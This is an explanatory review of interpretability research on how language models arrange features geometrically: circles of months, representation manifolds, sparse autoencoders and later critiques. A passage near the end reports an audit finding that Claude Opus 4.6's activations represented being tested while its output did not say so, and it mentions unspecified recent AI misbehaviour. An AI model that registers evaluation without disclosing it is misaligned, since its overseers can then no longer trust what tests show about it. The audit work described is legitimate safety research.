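Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically why such data produce a circle. They studied word embeddings of the word2vec type, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. To a good approximation, training factorises the matrix

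$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

whose entries are zero for words that meet only as often as chance predicts and positive for words that meet more often. With enough dimensions, and if $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two word vectors equals their entry in $M$. With fewer dimensions, the vectors keep only the largest components of the matrix.

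The twelve months form 66 pairs. Suppose that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of months between $i$ and $j$, so that January and February have the same value as June and July. The 66 values then reduce to six, one for each distance from one month to six. A matrix with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. For any whole number $k$,

$$\sum_{j} M_{ij}\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12},$$

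and the same equation holds with sines. Up to a common factor, month $j$ therefore has the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k j}{12}\Big)$$

in the plane that belongs to $k$. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which makes $\lambda_1$ the largest. The two leading principal components are then a cosine and a sine that go through one cycle a year, and this is a circle in calendar order. The faster waves are smaller and add ripples. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve.

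Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Even the flaws in the shapes reflected the text, with kinks in the curve for years at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles. However, the proof covers only word embeddings, so the theory does not guarantee the match observed in Gemma.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle came only from those 66 pairs by setting every month-month entry to the value expected by chance. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of the principal component calculation because the word is also a verb.) Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so neighbouring months have similar patterns of co-occurrence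 with other words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

This result depends on compression, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, each pair would have to match its own entry in $M$, and erasing the entries would erase the circle. With fewer dimensions, the vectors keep the patterns that many words share. The relative position of two features then depends less on how often they occur together than on whether they occur in the same contexts. That could also explain why features for different days are in order even though they rarely fire on the same token.

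Other symmetries lead to other shapes, and Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof to any group of symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. In Bach's chorales, two chords occur near each other about as often after both are transposed or inverted. From this they derived the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related, and found it in the chord embeddings. For stars and constellations, they predicted patterns on a sphere and found them in five of seven language models. They also checked the assumption about months in a smaller sample of Wikipedia, where the average for each distance predicted the individual pairs well ($R^2 = 0.87$).

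### Is a table of correlations an explanation?

Mendel was "on the fence" about whether a large correlation matrix counts as something he understands. For his 100 million features, the matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{15}$ distinct entries, one for each pair. The decoder matrix it was supposed to explain has about $4 \times 10^{11}$ entries in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the correlation matrix would have some 12,000 times as many. Compressing it does not help much, because in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the best compression of the co-occurrence matrix to a given number of dimensions is the word vectors themselves. Scherlis's complaint therefore has some force even when the correlations are facts about data.

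A reason for the correlations does satisfy Mendel's test. For example, many words are associated with a season, and words from nearby seasons tend to appear together. Karkada and colleagues turn this into a formula by giving each word $i$ a date $t_i$ and letting its probability at time of year $t$ be $P(i)\,(1+g(t-t_i))$, where $g$ is largest at zero. Co-occurrence then depends only on the difference between two words' dates, which implies the circle. A listener needs only the curve $g$ and a date for each word, and can understand both.

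For days, months and years, this is a good answer to Mendel. It explains their order, which he considered the interesting part. It keeps sparse features and directions that share a crowded space, but drops the idea that interference is only noise. Scherlis wrote in his review that he had not heard of an improved theory that could account for the geometry. Karkada and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues have come closest to one so far.

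Correlations between features explain the placement of only a limited part of what a model knows. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their statistics have a clear symmetry, and they expect many families of words to have none. Karkada and colleagues say that the geometry of hierarchical concepts still lacks an explanation, and Mendel took feature splitting as a sign of such a hierarchy. For most of the clusters in a UMAP plot, "these features occur in similar contexts" is probably true, but it is hardly more informative than saying that a cluster is about the Bay Area, an explanation Mendel had dismissed as ad hoc.

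None of these researchers has used co-activation to predict the angles between the feature vectors of a language model's SAE and then measured how far the actual angles differ from the predictions. Li and colleagues came closest, but they sorted 16,000 features into only two or three groups.

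## What the argument means for sparse autoencoders

Mendel described three kinds of theory that could account for feature geometry, each with different implications for SAEs. The most pessimistic is a hodge-podge, with one explanation for the circle of days, another for some tetrahedron, and no general theory behind them. He found this plausible but thought it much too early to conclude that it was true. Another possibility is a general theory that adds to superposition. Researchers would still list a model's features, but would then use new concepts to describe where the vectors lie. The closest example in 2024 was Anthropic's suggestion that features form a tree, in which a feature from a small dictionary is the parent of the features it splits into. Mendel speculated that distance in the tree might measure how differently later layers treat two features, but he could not see how a tree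 would explain a circle.

The last possibility is that another theory replaces superposition and explains why SAEs work as well as they do without treating their features as the model's units of computation. Mendel put "quite substantial probability" on this outcome.

### Could SAEs succeed for the wrong reason?

Mendel supported the idea of a replacement with a thought experiment in which every sentence on the internet is a point in a space, and the distance between two points equals their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near sentences about other blue things and also near sentences about boats. The points form overlapping clusters, and a clustering method will find "blue" and "boat". These clusters appear because people write many similar sentences, not because the space was built out of them, and any good map of meaning would contain them. If training an SAE is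 like clustering, it could produce sensible features even from a model that doesn't compute with them.

Mendel granted that a language model's activation space is not really a map of this kind. In a footnote he gave a more careful version, in which the training data contain far more structure than any model uses, and an SAE may pick out a different part of it from the one the model uses. He also accepted that better SAEs would weaken the suspicion, because fewer rival theories could explain their performance.

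Stefan Heimersheim tested the comparison with clustering. He used k-means, which sorts points into a fixed number of clusters and replaces each point with the average of its cluster, roughly like an SAE limited to one feature per token. He ran it on two layers of Pythia-70M, with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the dictionary sizes of public SAEs. At first, k-means seemed to explain up to 90 per cent of the variance in the activations, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features per token could match. Other researchers struggled to reproduce this and traced the problem to his formula for explained variance. The corrected figure is 72 to 87 per cent, about the same as basic SAEs and below better ones, which often exceed 90. Heimersheim concluded that the result was evidence neither for SAEs nor against them. In another researcher's test on GPT-2, clustering explained about 87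 per cent of the variance and an SAE with 32 active features explained about 95.

The better SAEs capture something that k-means clustering misses, though they also use many more numbers per token. A high share of explained variance is still weak evidence that activations are sums of features, since k-means reaches most of that share without adding anything together. But k-means explains far more variance than it could if the activations were Gaussian noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions. Choosing one of 16,000 clusters gives about 14 bits of information, which could account for less than 4 per cent of the variance in such noise. The activations must therefore be concentrated somehow, but the test does not show whether they form clusters or just vary mostly along a few directions.

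Another check is to apply SAEs to a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so any interpretable features found in it must reflect the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the standard automatic scores for SAE features, which measure how well a written description of a feature matches the inputs it fires on, do not separate trained models from random ones. This is what Mendel's thought experiment would predict. The features of a trained model may still reflect more than the text, but these scores cannot be used to show this.

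### Adding to superposition

Most of the theoretical work since 2024 has tried to extend superposition rather than replace it. Engels and colleagues kept the linear representation hypothesis's claim that an activation is a sparse sum of features, but dropped its claim that every feature lies along a single line. Their revised formula, which they call the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, gives each feature a small subspace.

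A hypothesis that allows multidimensional features needs a rule for what counts as one feature, since otherwise any collection of directions could count as one. Under the rule Engels and colleagues use, a feature may not split into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. The two scores they gave the ring of days test it against this rule. The rule makes their hypothesis stricter than the original, which allowed any amount of dependence between one-dimensional features. They cite Mendel's post, along with three other works, as part of the discussion that produced the two-part formulation. This is the post's clearest documented effect on later theory.

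Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, drew the same distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His note was prompted by Engels and colleagues and does not mention Mendel. For Olah, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional. If multi-dimensional features exist, he wrote, "most mechanistic interpretability work can adapt with little change", whereas a failure of addition or scaling would reopen many questions.

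Olah's conditions require each point on a feature manifold to extend into a ray from the origin, with length representing intensity and angle representing meaning. The cone of days in GPT-2 fits this description. He also asked when such a shape is one feature rather than several that occur together, and suggested looking for continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single continuous feature. In later steering experiments, Gupta and colleagues found only tiny shifts for clock times in Llama's early layers. By Olah's criterion, the days there look more like seven separate rays that happen to lie in the same plane.

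Neither of these proposals says what the distance between two points on a manifold means. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, supply a theory of this. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year around a loop. Each value $z$ has a unit vector $\phi(z)$, and they assume that for nearby values cosine similarity depends only on distance:

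$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g(0)=1,\quad g'(0)<0 .$$

Since both vectors have length 1, it follows that

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2-2\,\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') \approx -2g'(0)\,d(z,z')^2 .$$

Small steps in activation space are therefore proportional to small steps in the concept. Adding up these steps shows that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the concept, even though the angle between two distant points may be a poor measure of how far apart they are in the concept.

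Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's representation of the years of the twentieth century. The years lie in almost perfect order along a curve (a rank correlation above 0.99), but the distances don't match the number of years between them. They do match, with a correlation of 0.99, if the position of a year is $\log(2019-\text{year})$, 2019 being the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. But they chose the logarithm after the plain count of years had failed, and they acknowledge that they have no way to choose a distance for something like emotions.

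They also offer a reason why these curves bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. A later layer can directly read only linear functions of the activation. If that layer needs only $z$, a simple arc is enough, but if it also needs $z^2$ and $z^3$, the curve has to bend into further dimensions that supply them. On this account, extra bends that look like noise in a plot may be useful to the model.

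The theory from Modell and colleagues is close to the addition Mendel hoped for, and they cite his post among works showing that all-or-nothing features do not explain everything. The theory gives the angles within a feature a meaning that can be stated in words. It does not explain the angles between features, because it still assumes that different features are nearly orthogonal. Its definition of a feature would allow a whole cluster from a UMAP plot to count as one feature whose values form a tree, so it might cover hierarchies too. But this only renames the cluster unless someone can say in advance what the distances in the tree should be.

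### What an SAE does with a manifold

An SAE represents features as single vectors, not as curves or surfaces. Bhalla and colleagues worked out two ways it could still represent a manifold. A compact group of features could span the manifold's subspace and fire together on every point, so that one can read the position on the manifold from the strengths of a few features. Or the features could tile the manifold, each firing only on one region, in which case one has to know which tiles belong together.

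In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, SAEs came closest to compact capture when about four features could be active at a time. When fewer could be active, the manifolds broke up across unrelated groups of features, and when more could, many redundant features fired at every point. Bhalla and colleagues call this redundancy dilution. They also found it in SAEs of five designs trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where reconstructing a manifold well took far more features than it had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of these SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Someone looking at only one of these features would not guess that it was part of a timeline.

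To find which features belong together, they fitted a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The Ising model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big),$$

where $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature fires and $J_{ij}$ for the direct link between two features. Features that jointly span a manifold have positive links, while tiles that exclude one another have strongly negative ones. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and turned up a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

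In a test with the top three features for each of three manifolds, cosine similarity failed to sort the features into the right groups, whereas the Ising links and a simpler measure of co-activation succeeded. This complicates Mendel's argument, because the activations have a meaningful shape that, in this test, showed up in the firing patterns but not in the positions of the decoder vectors. Nine features are a small sample, and Engels and colleagues did find the days of the week through cosine similarity in other models. Still, the geometry of a model's activations differs from the geometry of an SAE's dictionary, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

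Bhalla and colleagues think manifolds explain several known failings of SAEs. Two training runs may learn different dictionaries because they tile the same surface differently, and steering with a single feature may work badly because it pushes the activation off the surface. These explanations are plausible, but they account for failures that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones.

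Tiling could also waste a large part of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat an SAE as having $N$ entries to share out among features, the $i$-th most common of which occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If each feature needs only one entry, an SAE with $N$ entries finds $N$ features. Suppose instead that every feature is a manifold on which the loss keeps falling as $n^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n$ entries. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the SAE does better to keep tiling common manifolds than to learn rare features, and the number it discovers grows only as

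$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

For instance, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only about 40 times as many features. Even a single manifold can limit how many features an SAE finds. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Large SAEs miss many features, which Chris Olah attributed in July 2024 to most features being extremely rare. He noted that Anthropic's largest dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, although Claude also knew about small coffee shops there, and he estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Rarity would produce this gap even without manifolds, so the gap doesn't show that SAEs waste entries on them. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs do, since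 nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. The problem may not arise if real manifolds resemble the cone of days, a shape on which extra entries soon stop helping.

### Doubts about decomposing activations

In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues against the belief that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model. Smith mentions Mendel only in a footnote about features that combine. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE with enough capacity might learn all nine coloured shapes instead of the six properties. Smith's main objection, which does not concern geometry, is that knowledge can be tacit. A chess program may choose a move because of a search through thousands of positions, with no component that represents the reason. A catalogue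 of features would omit such knowledge, however well one understood the geometry of the feature vectors.

*Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a January 2025 post from Apollo Research, is closer to Mendel's concerns. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Mendel makes this distinction in a footnote, and the post develops it into a general objection. It links to his post and lists a better understanding of feature geometry as one possible remedy. Both posts came from the same organisation within seven months, so the overlap may be due as much to conversation as to reading.

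One of its examples is a curve in ten dimensions that an SAE covers with 500 features. The model might treat the same curve as 100 directions, packed closely where its later computations need precision and sparsely elsewhere. Nothing in the activations shows where that is. Another example explains Smith's coloured shapes. For a blue square, an SAE needs two active features if colour and shape are separate but only one if it has a feature for blue squares, so the sparsity penalty favours the combination, even if later layers read colour and shape independently. (This reverses when many things are active at once. With three colours and three shapes present together, separate features need six active entries and combinations need nine.)

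Critics in the comments replied that researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it and watching the output, and that a human-readable description would be valuable even if it divided things up differently from the model. Such tests help researchers check a feature they have already found, but they don't help much with finding the right set of features, which is the problem Mendel raises.

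The post's most radical remedy is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. In parameter decomposition, researchers try to split the weights into simple parts that each carry out some piece of the computation, without first looking for features. This is attractive because the weights contain everything the model does and nothing that it ignores. But there are far more weights than activations, and Mendel's standard for an explanation still applies, since a list of weight components that nobody understands is no better than an unexplained decoder matrix. Apollo Research was already working on the method in January 2025, and later posts about it link to Mendel's. A list of research directions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to fund (February 2025) and the essay "Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic" (June 2025) also link to it. These links show that people working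 on the subject knew the post, but not that it changed what they funded or studied.

Doubts about the usefulness of SAEs have a different origin. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks, the practical jobs an SAE might help with. A method can do poorly on such tasks for many reasons, so the results neither support Mendel's argument nor depend on it. In December 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure. Smith and Joshua Engels, the first author of the circle paper, both helped write *A Pragmatic Vision*, but this overlap does not show that the geometry of features contributed to the change.

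### How researchers regard SAEs in late 2026

Researchers still use SAEs but expect less of them. In a later review of the 2024 essay, Smith wrote that the belief that SAE features are a model's true variables had become much less common, and that SAEs were useful mainly for exploration and debugging. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, note that others have used SAEs to debug deployed models and to look for biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. They regard grouping SAE features after training as a workaround until a tool exists that treats manifolds as basic units. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* call SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduce a variant that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation.

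According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, and SAEs were part of that effort. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems that needs investigating, and newer models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. These reasons are about urgency and would hold even if SAE features were exactly what the superposition hypothesis says they are.

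Anthropic has developed other ways of reading activations. One is the Jacobian lens, a linear map that reads out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers, which the October 2026 *Circuits Updates* improve on. Another is close to Mendel's test of understanding, in which a listener has to rebuild an activation space from a description in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that text. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

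The second copy differs from Mendel's listener in a way that matters for feature geometry. The copy starts with the original model's weights, so it already has the model's way of arranging concepts, which the listener lacks. If the description mentions Tuesday, the copy can put Tuesday in the right place without an explanation of why it belongs there.
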